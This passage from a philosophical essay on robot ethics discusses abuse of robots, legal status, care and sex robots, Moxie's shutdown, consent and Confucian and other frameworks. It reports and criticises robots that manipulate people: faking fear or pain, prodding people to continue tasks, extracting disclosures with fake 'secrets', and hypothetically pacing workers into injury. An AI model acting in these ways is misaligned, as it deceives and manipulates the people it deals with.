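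- while nobody was, η fell by 0.5t, down to a minimum of 0

The robot was calm when its anger level was below 65, mildly angry from 65 and strongly angry from 95. A child who stood in front of a calm robot would make it mildly angry after about 33 seconds and strongly angry after about 48. Once its anger had peaked, the robot needed 70 undisturbed seconds to calm down. The researchers made its anger rise faster than it fell because human anger does the same.

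The "furious" robot spun from side to side, swung its arm and shouted at the child to get out of the way. Children blocked it 2.91 times on average, compared with 4.65 for the calm robot. Quiet, suppressed anger and teacher-like scolding made no significant difference to how often children blocked the robot. None of the three behaviors significantly reduced the total time children spent blocking it, partly because a few stayed in front of it whatever it did.

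The researchers suspect that the furious robot worked because it was scary. Nine children called it scary, but seven said the same of the scolding robot, so fear may not be the whole explanation. Pity doesn't seem to have had much effect. Fifteen children said at least some of the robots looked troubled, but only four said they felt sorry for them, while 13 said they felt curious or amused. One explained, "I felt sorry for [the robot], but I give priority to curiosity."

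If people abuse robots out of curiosity, a robot might discourage them by becoming less interesting. Shelly, a tortoise-like robot for children, pulls its head and limbs into its shell for a while when a child hits it. When the pause was the right length, children abused the robot less and still wanted to play. Hiding leaves the attacker with nothing to watch, and the robot doesn't have to act as if it were in pain.

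A display of distress may work better on bystanders. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, 48 participants saw someone mistreat a robot while doing a memory task, and the robot's emotional reactions could prompt them to intervene. Connolly and colleagues found that other robots in a group could also prompt people to help. Nishiwaki and colleagues caution that both experiments took place in laboratories, with small robots and only two people present. It is not known how well this would work on a crowded street with a drunk attacker.

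Faked pain might also be so convincing that a bystander tries to stop such a man, risking real injury to prevent pain that, as far as anyone knows, does not exist. This seems to me the strongest reason against robots that fake pain.

 The attacker can hardly complain that the robot deceived him, but the person who came to its rescue can.

Marieke Wieringa, a researcher at Radboud University, has warned that a company could sell a virtual pet that shows distress when it needs feeding, then charge its owner for the food. Nishiwaki and colleagues ask who would be responsible if a robot's display of anger badly frightened a child, and they leave open whether robots should show anger at all.

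A siren is easier to defend, because it truthfully signals that someone is tampering with the robot. A robot could also truthfully say that it is carrying somebody's dinner. There is a little evidence that this would move people. In *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), a field study of passers-by who came across a stuck robot, two people were also concerned for its owner or the customer, and one of them said they worried that a delivery would be late. Nine others understood that the robot was in difficulty but remained indifferent.

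### What the law protects

The law treats an attack on a robot mainly as an attack on property, and its seriousness depends largely on the cost of the damage. In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 of damage and one causing less. He had allegedly stomped on one Waymo and caved in its windscreen while a passenger was inside (CBS News, *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*), but the counts do not cover the passenger's fright.

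Attacking a robot may not be a crime if it causes no damage. The Denver district attorney's office said it did not believe the man with the eggs had committed a crime, because he had not damaged the cars. Waymo pointed to cleaning costs of up to $2,000 and the time its cars spent out of service. Officials continued to investigate.

Police in Philadelphia instead cited Marvin for disorderly conduct, a public order offense. She then learned that a Pennsylvania law, Act 106 of 2020, classes delivery robots as pedestrians. Drivers must yield to them at crossings, and the robots must yield to cyclists and people on foot. This is a traffic rule that benefits the company and its customers, not a right held by the robots.

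None of these laws would stop an owner from beating his own robot in private. Animal-cruelty laws, by contrast, restrict what people may do even to animals they own. In a 2012 We Robot conference paper, Darling proposed similar protection for social robots. Her case rests on people's tendency to treat lifelike robots as if they were alive, and on the worry that people who are cruel to such robots will become more callous towards animals and other people. She did not claim that robots suffer. The duty behind the law would be indirect, like Kant's duty regarding dogs, so the proposal does not support the agent-harm claim. It also avoids much of Birhane and van Dijk's objection to robot rights, because its purpose is to protect living beings.

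Deciding which robots to protect would be difficult. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of someone physically mistreating a spider-like, a two-legged or a humanoid robot. Whether viewers gave the robot moral consideration depended on how human it looked. A law that followed public sympathy would therefore protect humanoids first, although many of the robots that people attack in the street are box-shaped and run on wheels.

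### Whether cruelty to robots spreads

The available evidence for Darling's premise that abusing robots makes people worse is weak. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots* found that people who verbally abuse robots tend to be more antisocial in general. Abusing robots may have made them that way, but they may also have been antisocial already and treat robots as badly as they treat everything else. In that case, banning robot abuse would not change them.

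Many people believe that rudeness to robots can also harm people. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants disapproved of being rude even to a rude robot, mainly because of the effect on other people or on the rude person. One predicted that it would become a habit. Half of the participants also found such rudeness understandable to some extent, and a few reasoned that it is better to be rude to a robot than to a human. Their reasoning fits the opposite theory, that robots let people work off their anger harmlessly. The participants' opinions don't show which theory is right.

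There is some evidence that people treat robots and humans differently. In the study of free gifts, nobody abused the humans who made the same offer as Nao. But the study recorded only how people behaved at that moment, so it is little evidence of how years of kicking robots might affect someone.

A good test of the premise would randomly assign people either to mistreat a robot repeatedly or to do something harmless with it, then observe how they treated other people over the following months. None of the studies described here did this. Until one does, the premise is a reasonable worry, particularly about children, but a poor basis for a criminal law. The Osaka research does suggest that abuse spreads from one child to another. A mall could send an adult over when the first child starts, even if nobody yet knows how the abuse affects that child's character.

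### Electronic persons

Legislators have mostly discussed a different question, whether a robot could be a *legal person*, which can have its own legal rights and duties, as a company can. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways to deal with damage caused by robots. One, in paragraph 59(f) of its resolution, was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good the damage they cause. The paragraph was about compensating people injured by robots and included no protection for robots that people attack. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

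Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law denying it in 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah barred its government bodies and courts from recognising AI as a legal person. Ohio legislators introduced a bill in 2025 that would also declare AI systems nonsentient, but they could be wrong about this if Torrance is right that a whole society can be mistaken about sentience.

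These laws would not prevent a state from adopting Darling's proposal. Idaho and Utah deny personhood to animals in the same provisions, and both still punish animal cruelty.

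## Care, companion and sex robots and the person who takes part

An encounter with a robot can leave someone worse off even when everyone involved has acted reasonably. A care home may buy a machine that lifts residents safely, or parents may give their daughter a robot friend whose maker then runs out of money, and the resident or the girl may still be harmed. Such cases test the interaction claim better than an attack in the street does, because there is no obvious culprit whose conduct would explain the harm.

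### Washing and lifting

*Vulnerable Bodies in Human–Robot Interactions* (Parviainen and Pirhonen, 2017) starts from the philosopher Edmund Husserl's distinction between two ways of regarding a body. The *physical body* is the bones, nerves and circulation that a doctor examines. The *lived body* is the body as a person feels it and acts with it. It doesn't end at the skin, since people can feel crowded by someone who hasn't touched them.

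Parviainen and Pirhonen's main example is a shower in a nursing home. The resident feels the water, the air and how hard the nurse wipes her skin, and may sense the nurse's mood from these. The nurse notices a slight tremble, realises that the resident is not calm and changes what she is doing. A robot could measure and respond to the resident's pulse and skin temperature, but it could not understand the situation from her point of view. They conclude that robots can take care of elderly people but cannot care about them.

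Parviainen and Pirhonen think this matters especially for people with dementia, who can often still communicate through gesture and touch when their memory is failing. Yet according to research they cite, elderly people are touched less as they become more confused. Parviainen and Pirhonen suspect that ethics has neglected the problem because it treats the body mainly as something to protect from interference. Human rights principles defend bodily integrity but don't explicitly mention a right to be touched.

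Nurses can also wash a body and ignore the person, as Parviainen and Pirhonen admit and as Audrey's first meal showed. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) attributes to Meacham and Studley the further objection that we do not require professional carers to feel any particular emotion, as long as they behave well. If a nurse who feels nothing can give good care, a robot might be able to as well.

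The shower example partly answers this, because the nurse helps the resident by noticing the tremble and understanding it, whether or not she is fond of the resident. But engineers could build a robot that detects trembling better than a tired nurse does, and Parviainen and Pirhonen say only that human perception goes far beyond a robot's "at least for now". Even a much better robot would presumably not mind whether the resident was frightened. Some residents will care about that a great deal, while others may prefer a machine. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 248 publications and found many warnings about the loss of human touch, but also the argument that human carers unavoidably intrude on people's privacy. A woman who hates strangers seeing her undressed might choose to have a robot wash her, and any right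 to be touched must leave her free to make that choice.

Parviainen and Pirhonen, who do not oppose robots in care homes, propose thinking of a "care triangle" of carer, resident and robot. When a nurse lifts a resident, the resident has to trust her, and this can strengthen the bond between them. If a robot takes the weight, the nurse can use her hands to support and reassure the resident. But a home could also let the robot do the lifting alone and employ fewer nurses. A resident might then go a whole day without any person touching her, and an inspector who checked each lift separately would miss this because every lift would be safe and correct.

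### What Paro does for residents

Most of the evidence on robots and touch in dementia care concerns Paro, a robot seal that residents hold and stroke. Paro does not wash or lift anyone, so trials of it test the argument about touch only indirectly, but they can show whether contact with a robot benefits people.

The most recent large review, Kim and Jeon's *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, covers 34 randomised trials of several kinds of robot, with 2,476 participants of all ages. The table gives four of its seven pooled results. Each effect is the difference between the robot group and the comparison group in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 moderate. Positive numbers favour the robot.

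| Outcome | Trials | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric symptoms of dementia | 6 | 650 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 |
| Agitation | 4 | 484 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 |
| Depression | 7 | 620 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 472 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 |

Only the first result is statistically significant, and it lost significance in five of six cases when Kim and Jeon left out one trial at a time. They rated none of the 34 trials as having a low risk of bias, partly because patients and staff inevitably know who has been given a robot.

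All four agitation trials used Paro. An earlier review, *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, pooled two Paro trials and found an effect on agitation of the same size, 0.32, which it reported as significant. The two reviews therefore differ more over how certain the benefit is than over its size. Other findings are more positive. *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* (2025) found a medium-sized benefit that lasted. A review by Ong and colleagues, summarised in *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, found improvements in mood, agitation and social interaction but not in quality of life. Paro probably calms some residents, but it seems that nobody has shown it improves their lives overall.

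The two trials in the robopet review compared Paro with a home's ordinary care. If residents in ordinary care sit alone for most of the afternoon, a robot could do them some good and still be a poor substitute for company. One of the publications that Leineweber and colleagues reviewed uses a similar comparison in the robot's favour, arguing that during a pandemic the alternative to a companion robot may be no companion at all.

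*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what happens when staff are less involved. Staff in six Japanese group homes put Paro on a table in the common room for an hour, announced that it was there and then intervened only if somebody monopolised the seal. Of the 85 residents in the final analysis, 53 had one session a week and 32 had three. After a month, care workers' ratings of how much the residents' symptoms burdened them had improved by 3.29 points more in the homes with three sessions, on a scale that runs to 60. There was no significant difference between the two groups in the symptoms themselves.

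The trial had no group without Paro, and the care workers who supplied the ratings knew how often the robot was used. One of the researchers also works at the institute that developed Paro. Still, the clearer benefit went to the staff, which need not be bad for residents, since a less strained carer may be more patient. Parviainen and Pirhonen would want to know what the carers did with the hour. The robot helped with care, as it is supposed to in the triangle, if they spent the hour with residents who needed company, but it has replaced the carers if the home treats the hour as a saving.

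Robert and Linda Sparrow object to such robots even when residents enjoy them. As Berzuk and colleagues summarise their argument, people want someone to care about them, and because a robot can't, it can satisfy them only by deceiving them. The Sparrows add that we have a duty to see the world accurately. That duty seems harsh on a woman with advanced dementia who cannot remember that Paro, a robot seal, is a machine. She may also just like stroking it, which involves no false belief. The duty of honesty falls more naturally on the people around her, who should not tell her that the seal has missed her, or tell her daughter that it can replace visits.

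### Restricted expressivity

A sex robot brings touch into a part of life where people expect touch to be mutual. In *A Semblance of Aliveness*, van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe (2019) define a sex robot as one that looks human, is intended for sex but can do other things, and senses and responds without a live operator. They use the enactive approach to describe two ways its body differs from a person's.

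A person's skin, like a cell's membrane, both separates her from her surroundings and exposes her to them, so other people can comfort or hurt her through it. Van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe quote Jean Améry, who survived torture and the Holocaust and wrote that the boundaries of his body were also the boundaries of his self. A robot has no self that a scratch on its silicone skin could threaten.

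The other difference is what they call *restricted expressivity*. People express themselves on purpose, for example by reaching out a hand, and also involuntarily, by blushing or shivering. Other people notice very fine differences in these expressions. In one line of research, people watching someone reach for an object could tell, before the movement was finished, whether that person meant to cooperate or compete. A robot has a much smaller and coarser range of expression, so responding to it takes less skill.

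Van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe conclude that a sex robot can offer only a fantasy of reciprocity, by which they mean two beings recognising each other as having minds. They see a robot as a tool whose behaviour is never truly spontaneous, whereas human partners misread and surprise each other and learn by correcting misunderstandings. This argument is weaker now that a robot with a language model can produce remarks that neither its user nor its designers foresaw. Their point about exposure holds up better, because such a robot still risks nothing by being touched or rejected.

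The philosopher Charles Ess reaches a similar verdict through virtue ethics. He holds that good sex includes wanting the other person to want us, and a robot cannot want us. But he also warns that belittling robots for lacking autonomy can revive old patriarchal and racist attitudes, according to Loh and Loh (2023) in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*.

Van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe do not want a ban. They think the features that make a robot a limited partner could make it helpful to some autistic adults. Temple Grandin, an autistic writer, describes having to infer social signals that other people simply see. She built a "squeeze machine" that hugs her firmly, under her own control, and she feels it helps her empathise with others. A sex robot's expressions would be few and clear, and its user could neither hurt it nor be hurt by its rejection. He might use it to practise, with the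 robot becoming more expressive as he gained confidence. Or he might just enjoy it, since they see no reason why an autistic person's sex life should have to be educational. They suggest that some people recovering from sexual trauma might benefit for similar reasons.

Van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe present all this as a possibility to investigate. They insist that researchers ask autistic people themselves, who differ greatly in what they want from sex and what they find hard about it. They also report that some disabled people suspect the industry of talking about disability to make its products look respectable. When van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe wrote, they knew of no research on how people interact with sex robots.

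Another difficulty with the suggestion about practice is that learners get used to the signals they practise on. In sex, the most important signal to recognise is reluctance, which people often show by stiffening or going quiet before they say anything. A robot that never shows reluctance gives its user no practice in noticing it.

### A partner that never refuses

Designers could build a sex robot that sometimes refuses sex, but Sparrow argued in 2017 that this would create new problems. He thinks it is wrong to build a robot that refuses so that its user can act out a rape. Such an act represents the rape of a woman. It may make real rapes more likely, but whether or not it does, Sparrow thinks it expresses disrespect for women and reveals a serious defect of character. Even if the designers had better intentions, some users would probably ignore the refusal out of curiosity.

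Sparrow also considers a robot that never refuses. Sex with it might represent sex with a willing woman, or sex with a woman who has no way of saying no, which would again be rape. He doesn't settle which is right, so he concludes only that such a robot may be morally problematic.

Danaher has defended sex robots against arguments of this kind. He replies that a robot's symbolism can change because it depends on how people design, sell and use the robot. Makers could give it a different body, or program it to ask what its user wants and to expect the user to ask in return. He also doubts that anyone can predict the effects on users, since researchers have long argued about the effects of pornography. He would rather allow careful experiments and change the designs that turn out badly than ban the robots.

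Danaher is right that meanings can change, but his reply works better for some robots than for others. A vibrator never refuses, but nobody thinks it represents a person without a choice. The problem arises when a robot looks like a woman and acts as if it were agreeing, because it could not have refused. Designers can remove that problem by making the robot less like a person, but most manufacturers and their customers do not want that. They could also have a robot stop responding whenever its user ignored a refusal. That would give the learner some practice in stopping and make the robot poorly suited to acting out a rape fantasy, though a determined user could carry on with the inert machine.

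The interaction claim has some force here. An engineer examining the robot would find nobody the user could wrong, and one evening with it may harm no one. Any damage would lie in what a man comes to expect after years with a partner that is never tired or unwilling. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and van Grunsven and van Wynsberghe could cite no studies on it. Sparrow's charge of disrespect doesn't depend on the answer, but it applies only to robots that represent women or some other group of people.

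### When Moxie's maker closed

In late 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing because an expected investment had fallen through. It made Moxie, a small $799 robot with an animated face that talked with young children and was meant to help them develop social and emotional skills. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, and Embodied warned owners that their robots would stop working when the servers shut down. It said it could not offer refunds in most cases, and it gave parents a letter to help them explain to their children what was happening.

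Some parents posted videos of their children crying at the news, and others looked for a way to keep the robots running. A few weeks after the announcement, Embodied released OpenMoxie, free software that let owners run a replacement server on a home computer. Moxie could then keep working in families where someone was able to set up the software.

The children were harmed if they lost a companion they loved, and the letter shows that Embodied expected them to be upset. It is less obvious that anyone wronged them. A company does not wrong its customers merely by running out of money, and children also grieve for hamsters, which parents buy knowing that they will die in a couple of years. But nobody chose how long hamsters live, whereas Embodied chose to build a friend for children that would work only as long as the company could pay for its servers. It therefore owed the children a plan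 for when the money ran out. Embodied was able to release OpenMoxie within weeks, which suggests that it could have prepared something similar earlier.

Parents have their own complaint if the company did not make clear before they paid that the robot depended on its servers. Disclosing this in small print would hardly be enough. Berzuk and colleagues note that a parent who wants a robot to help a child usually has to accept the maker's terms, and may feel unable to refuse if the child seems to need it. The benefit was also uncertain. Kim and Jeon pooled five trials in which humanoid robots were meant to improve autistic children's social skills. The trials included only 151 children in total, and the pooled result was compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. None of this is relevant to whether Moxie itself lost anything when the servers closed.

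Adults can be affected just as strongly. In 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot without a body, stopped it from having erotic conversations. Its users knew they had been talking to a program, but Berzuk and colleagues report that the change distressed users so much that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and that it later restored the feature for existing users.

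### Why knowing may not be enough

Berzuk and colleagues, who are computer scientists and lawyers, argue that clearly labelling a robot as unfeeling is not enough to let people decide freely how attached to become. They base this on what informed consent requires. In medicine, a patient who has only been handed a leaflet has not properly consented. She must also understand what the doctor proposes to do and be free to decide.

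Berzuk and colleagues argue that social robots can interfere with both understanding and freedom. A robot that smiles and follows someone with its eyes sets off responses that people don't choose. Babies follow a robot's gaze as they would a person's, and adults attribute agency to a stick if it moves in the right way. Physical presence seems to matter, since people sympathise more with a distressed robot in the room than with a similar character on a screen. Berzuk and colleagues compare the result to watching a film, where viewers grow fond of characters they know do not exist.

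In other experiments, robots influenced what people did. In one, participants could leave a tedious task whenever they liked, but when they tried to, a robot prodded them to continue. Almost half obeyed, even though many protested and thought the robot was broken or mistaken. Some explained that there was no point in arguing with a machine that could not understand an objection, so knowing it was a machine was part of why they obeyed. In another experiment, a robot got people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own.

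Berzuk and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often stage such experiments to produce a striking effect. Many people also resisted the robots' influence. More than half of the participants stopped the tedious task, and most people who heard Nao's plea still tried to switch it off. The evidence suggests that telling people the truth about a robot doesn't reliably free them from its influence, but it doesn't show that nobody can consent to dealing with one. Knowing the truth probably helps least when the influence builds up slowly, because a child who becomes attached to Moxie never decides to, whereas Nao's listeners had a single odd request to consider.

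Berzuk and colleagues recommend that designers narrow the gap between what a robot appears to be and what it is, as far as its purpose allows. They admit that some gap will always remain, because a social robot works by prompting people to treat it as if it were alive. They want designers to weigh that gap against the benefits case by case, and to try not to mislead users about anything that matters to their decision. A robot that seems cheerful when it isn't may do little harm, but it matters much more if a robot closes its eyes and keeps filming through a camera located elsewhere.

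### Honesty, consent and care

The duty of honesty already covers much of this. A company that hides a camera, or lets parents think a robot will last as long as its battery, misleads its customers. Consent seems harder, because it normally works by giving people information and leaving the choice to them, but the law already recognises that this isn't always enough. Berzuk and colleagues give the example of a bar, which must take steps to protect its customers because it profits from selling them something that weakens their judgment. A company that profits from people's attachment to a robot might owe them something similar. Berzuk and colleagues believe that social robots fall between the law's existing categories, but this remedy comes from existing law.

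The idea of care explains what was wrong in the home where the robot did all the lifting. The home owes each resident a tolerable life as well as safe lifts, and it fails her if her days pass without human contact, even when every task is done correctly. The ethical framework that Parviainen and Pirhonen present as new takes much from nursing ethics, under which nurses have long been expected to respond to the particular person in front of them.

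Sex robots fit these duties least well. A man who knows what he has bought has not been deceived, and there is nobody in the robot whose consent he could ignore. If years with it make him worse at noticing when a woman is unwilling, he is at fault for what he then does to her, and the manufacturer may share the blame if it could have foreseen this. Assigning that blame requires no new duty, but evidence that sex robots have this effect is lacking.

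People often have to look closely at an encounter to tell whether they are fulfilling an ordinary duty. Most residents in the Japanese trial could not have followed an explanation of the research, so their relatives or guardians signed the consent forms. Staff also asked the residents whenever possible, watched how they reacted when Paro first appeared, and left out anyone who showed an aversion to it. For someone with advanced dementia, turning away from Paro may be the only way left to refuse, and it works only if staff are watching.

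## Proposals for a separate framework

Ordinary duties of honesty, consent and care explain most of what can go wrong with a robot in a nursing home. Some philosophers and robot researchers still think that ethics needs an approach designed for robots. Their proposals range from an ancient account of respect to four questions for writers of research papers, and few would replace existing ethical theories.

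### Rites instead of rights

In 2023 the business ethicists Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler drew on Confucianism to argue that we should give robots rites rather than rights. The Chinese word for a rite, *li*, first referred to arranging vessels in a religious ceremony, but Confucian texts also use it for everyday practices such as giving presents and speaking politely.

Kim and Strudler define a rite as a sequence of symbolic acts, usually involving more than one agent, through which people recognise the value of what they are doing together and take a stance towards each other. A handshake is one example. When two acquaintances meet in the street, one smiles and holds out a hand, and the other turns, smiles back and takes it. By playing these parts in order, they acknowledge each other. Rites also shape the people who take part. Confucius taught that we become humane by restraining ourselves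 and returning to the rites, so a person learns respect partly by greeting people properly every day.

This gives the guest in the hotel lobby another reason to answer the robot's hello. Whether or not the robot minds being ignored, she neglects a practice that makes people more considerate if she doesn't answer.

Kim and Strudler use a view of the philosopher Joel Feinberg to contrast rites with rights. Suppose Vik humiliates his colleague Matt for no reason. Any witness can say that Vik behaved badly, but Matt has a special complaint, which Feinberg explains by saying that Vik violated Matt's right. Kim and Strudler reply that people can recognise a wrong without appealing to rights. They borrow an example from Craig Ihara, in which a basketball player fails to pass to a team-mate who is unmarked under the basket. The whole team can complain, but the team-mate doesn't claim that she had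 a right to the ball.

Kim and Strudler would give robots obligations that go with their roles but no rights, because they think rights turn people into opponents. A man who won't wash the dishes because he has "a right not to" is treating his wife like a stranger. Similarly, if robots had rights, people might come to see them as rivals. The European Parliament's "electronic persons" would also have had mainly an obligation, which was to pay for damage.

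### A role without interests

A robot might have a role in a rite even if it had no desires. In the *Analects*, a collection of Confucius's sayings, a student asks what sort of person he is, and Confucius compares him to a jade vessel used for sacrifices. Kim and Strudler explain that such a vessel is sacred because of its part in the ceremony, not its usefulness. They make a similar point about ballet, which is beautiful when the dancers perform their assigned steps, even if no dancer is beautiful alone.

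Kim and Strudler, however, want robots to be *rites-bearers*, agents that themselves observe rites, whereas nobody expects a vessel to do anything. They concede that no present robot has the mental and emotional capacities this requires, but they think future robots could have them if *functionalism* is true. On this theory, a mental state is whatever plays a certain part in producing behaviour and other mental states, so a robot that behaved and reasoned enough like us could take part in rites as fully as we do.

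Many philosophers believe that consciousness involves more than this. Kim and Strudler offer them a more tentative argument. In Japan, people respect mountains and widely regard it as wrong to develop them for profit, although mountains are not conscious. Robots could have a similar status. Kim and Strudler argue that we should give it to them because we make robots in our own image and degrade ourselves if we treat them without respect.

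That answer closely resembles Kant's argument against cruelty to dogs. If we should respect a robot because of what disrespect does to us, our duty regarding the robot is indirect. Kim and Strudler could reply that on their view nobody's value comes from properties they have on their own, so the duty to a robot is no more indirect than the duty to a human being. This reply is consistent, but it makes their account of human beings less plausible. Vik humiliated Matt, and Matt's complaint differs from a spectator's because he was the one who suffered. A theory on which Matt matters only in the way the jade vessel does leaves this out. If Kim and Strudler add that human beings also matter because of what they can suffer, then our duties regarding robots without feelings are indirect after all.

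They also speak of a robot's "good life", which suggests that it has interests after all, but they say that for now any conception of such a life has to depend on human purposes. They imagine an engineer working with Boston Dynamics' robot Atlas. Kicking Atlas to test its balance is compatible with its good life, because Atlas exists to extend what humans can do. Kicking it for fun would corrupt the engineer's character, and recklessly endangering it would let down the team preparing it for rescue work. These reasons all concern people, so the proposal gives no evidence that anyone can harm a robot. It does support the interaction claim, since it locates value in what participants do together.

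### Who assigns the roles

Discussing a sex robot, Kim and Strudler say that neither the maker's wish for profit nor the customer's wish for pleasure settles what its role should be. They say society has to ask what the robot is for and whether dealing with it helps people to live well. They would therefore not accept that a customer who beat a humanoid robot was respecting its role just because a company had sold it for that purpose.

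Societies have often assigned terrible roles, however. For centuries, Confucian teaching told wives to obey their husbands. Kim and Strudler answer that authority is legitimate only if whoever holds it is competent and committed to creating value for everyone involved. They think even a robot could meet this condition. In their example, workers moving packages in an Amazon warehouse should follow a robot's directions but object if its authority becomes illegitimate.

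The condition is a good one, but it is hard to see how a robot could be committed to anyone's interests. If a robot sets a pace that injures people, the workers need to complain to a manager who can change it. People can also use the condition to criticise rites, so it does not come from any particular rite. A consequentialist would readily ask whether an arrangement benefits everyone it affects.

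Kim and Strudler also accept that their approach works only for families, teams and other groups in which people have roles, and they would fall back on individual rights elsewhere. They quote Jiwei Ci's criticism that Confucians would be "socially and ethically at sea" among strangers. They hope that rites can turn strangers into members of a group, just as a funeral for a pet implies that the animal had a place in the family.

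A designer who adopted the proposal would give a robot a clear role and matching manners, and would let it voice objections to the people in charge. She would not make it pretend to have feelings, which would rule out Nao's claim to be scared. Confucius despised the "village goody man", who only seems virtuous, and Kim and Strudler think robots can avoid his hypocrisy. Users would treat the robot as a member of the team, and a bystander could object if someone mistreated it, as any player can object to a bad pass.

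This is a full ethical theory, but it is more than two thousand years old. If it works well for robots, that counts against the claim that they need a framework of their own, because an existing theory can handle these encounters. Even Western philosophers, whom Kim and Strudler associate with rights, have long recognised duties that come with roles such as parent or doctor.

### Ubuntu and Shinto

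Wareham's Ubuntu-based proposal also starts from relationships, but under it a community that welcomed a robot might eventually make it a person, whereas Kim and Strudler would only give it a role. Designers would try to build robots that can contribute to communal life, and users would include them in it. A bystander would then owe such a robot much of what she owes her neighbours. The proposal extends an existing theory to new candidates for personhood. If being welcomed is enough, though, it has the same weakness as the relational view, because nobody could wrong a robot that everyone had always treated as a thing.

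In Shinto, the indigenous religion of Japan, spirits called *kami* can dwell in mountains, trees and rocks. Japanese shrines and temples hold ceremonies to thank worn-out sewing needles for their work. An ethics informed by this outlook would treat respect for robots as part of a wider respect for things, so nobody would have to settle whether a robot has a mind. It would give manufacturers reason to build robots that last, owners reason to look after them and part with them respectfully, and passers-by reason not to damage them. It would supplement theories about how to treat people and animals. But it gives a social robot no stronger claim to respect than a needle, so it can't explain why kicking a robot with a face seems worse than kicking a box on wheels.

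### What a body changes

Other researchers argue for treating robots separately because robots have bodies. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017), Arnold and Scheutz urged researchers to go beyond short experiments in which one person deals with one robot. They wanted more work on how people respond to a robot's physical presence, whose interests the robot serves and how it affects relations within a group.

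In one of their scenarios, a child and a robot are in a living room, playing a clapping game that gets faster and faster. The child makes a mistake and pushes the robot in frustration, and a parent angrily yanks the child away. The robot detects the child's distress, puts a game on its chest screen and invites the child to sit in its warm lap. Earlier, it had played the manufacturer's jingle whenever someone gave it a high five.

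The robot comforts the child just when the parent should be making up with her, and the company has tied its jingle to moments of affection. A debate about whether the child wronged the robot would largely miss these concerns. Arnold and Scheutz ask where physical engagement ends and the manipulation of vulnerable people begins. They suggest that researchers compare ways for a robot to respond, such as distracting the child or encouraging her to turn to someone else in the room.

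In another scenario, a resident of a centre for older people asks a robot to keep a secret about her health, but the staff rely on the robot to report signs of illness. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that it might be better for the robot to tell her what it cannot keep secret, even if this disappoints her. So designers should make clear whom a robot works for, so that users know this before they confide in it. Designers should also study the robot's effects over months and include family members and other bystanders in the study. Arnold and Scheutz offer a research agenda, and their advice about the secret needs only the familiar duty not to mislead people.

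*Ethics of Corporeal, Co-present Robots as Agents of Influence* (Moon, Rismani and Van der Loos, 2021) reviews evidence that robots influence people through presence, touch and movement, however simple their software is. Some of the experiments repeat Solomon Asch's studies, in which people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone else in the group had given it. People also conform to groups of robots in the same room, especially when the answer is uncertain, and they conform more to these robots than to virtual characters. In another experiment, people working across a table from a robotic arm fell into its rhythm and slowed down when it did.

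Moon and colleagues point out that a factory could exploit this by gradually speeding up its robots, so that workers sped up without noticing and injured themselves, though they knew of no real case. An inspector who tested the robot alone would find nothing wrong with it, and the workers might not know why they were hurrying, so it matters to study the interaction. But once the inspector knows the cause, the employer's ordinary duty not to injure its workers is enough to show that the practice is wrong.

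Moon and colleagues' most striking example is less convincing. They cite a 2017 report which found that civilians living under American drones in Yemen had symptoms of post-traumatic stress whether or not they had lost a relative in an attack. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that other factors contributed, but conclude that the mere presence of robots can do serious harm. The drones kill people, though, so their presence is a threat in a way that a delivery robot's is not.

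Moon and colleagues conclude from such findings that designers should ask whether a robot ought to be present at all before they ask how it should behave. Users should know when a robot is nudging them and be able to stop it. Bystanders need particular attention because they feel a robot's presence without having chosen it. Moon and colleagues also mention Payr's term *interaction ethics* for the study of choices such as how a robot takes turns or changes the subject. They present these proposals as an addition to the ethics of AI, which they think had concentrated on software without a body.

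Küçükuncular (2026), in *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, draws the same boundary more sharply. He distinguishes informational and institutional harms, such as bias or loss of privacy, from kinetic and relational harms, such as collisions, unwanted touch and dependency. A robot that handles everyone's data fairly is still unacceptable if it pins people against a wall. He also separates *moral status*, which depends on whether a system is conscious, from *moral treatment*, which concerns how people will treat it and what duties follow for its makers. Researchers can study moral treatment without assuming that the robot feels anything.

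He says outright that his distinction is a scoping rule for researchers and not a new ethical theory. It comes down to four questions. For a delivery robot, they might go like this:

- **What is the system?** The robot, its remote supervisors and the company that sets its schedule.
- **How is it embodied?** It moves among people and can block or hit them.
- **What is the ethical question about?** In this case how it behaves on the pavement, though it could also be who answers for it.
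- **What does anyone claim about consciousness?** Only that passers-by may treat it as if it had a mind.

This checklist would help a researcher or a regulator avoid discussing the wrong thing. Küçükuncular wants designers to ensure that people can stop a robot in time and to be open with users about what it is, but he offers little specific advice for users or bystanders. *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*, from the Spanish research institute IIIA-CSIC, adds that robots must respect the privacy of physical spaces as well as protect data, which is relevant to bystanders such as a neighbour whose garden a passing robot can film.

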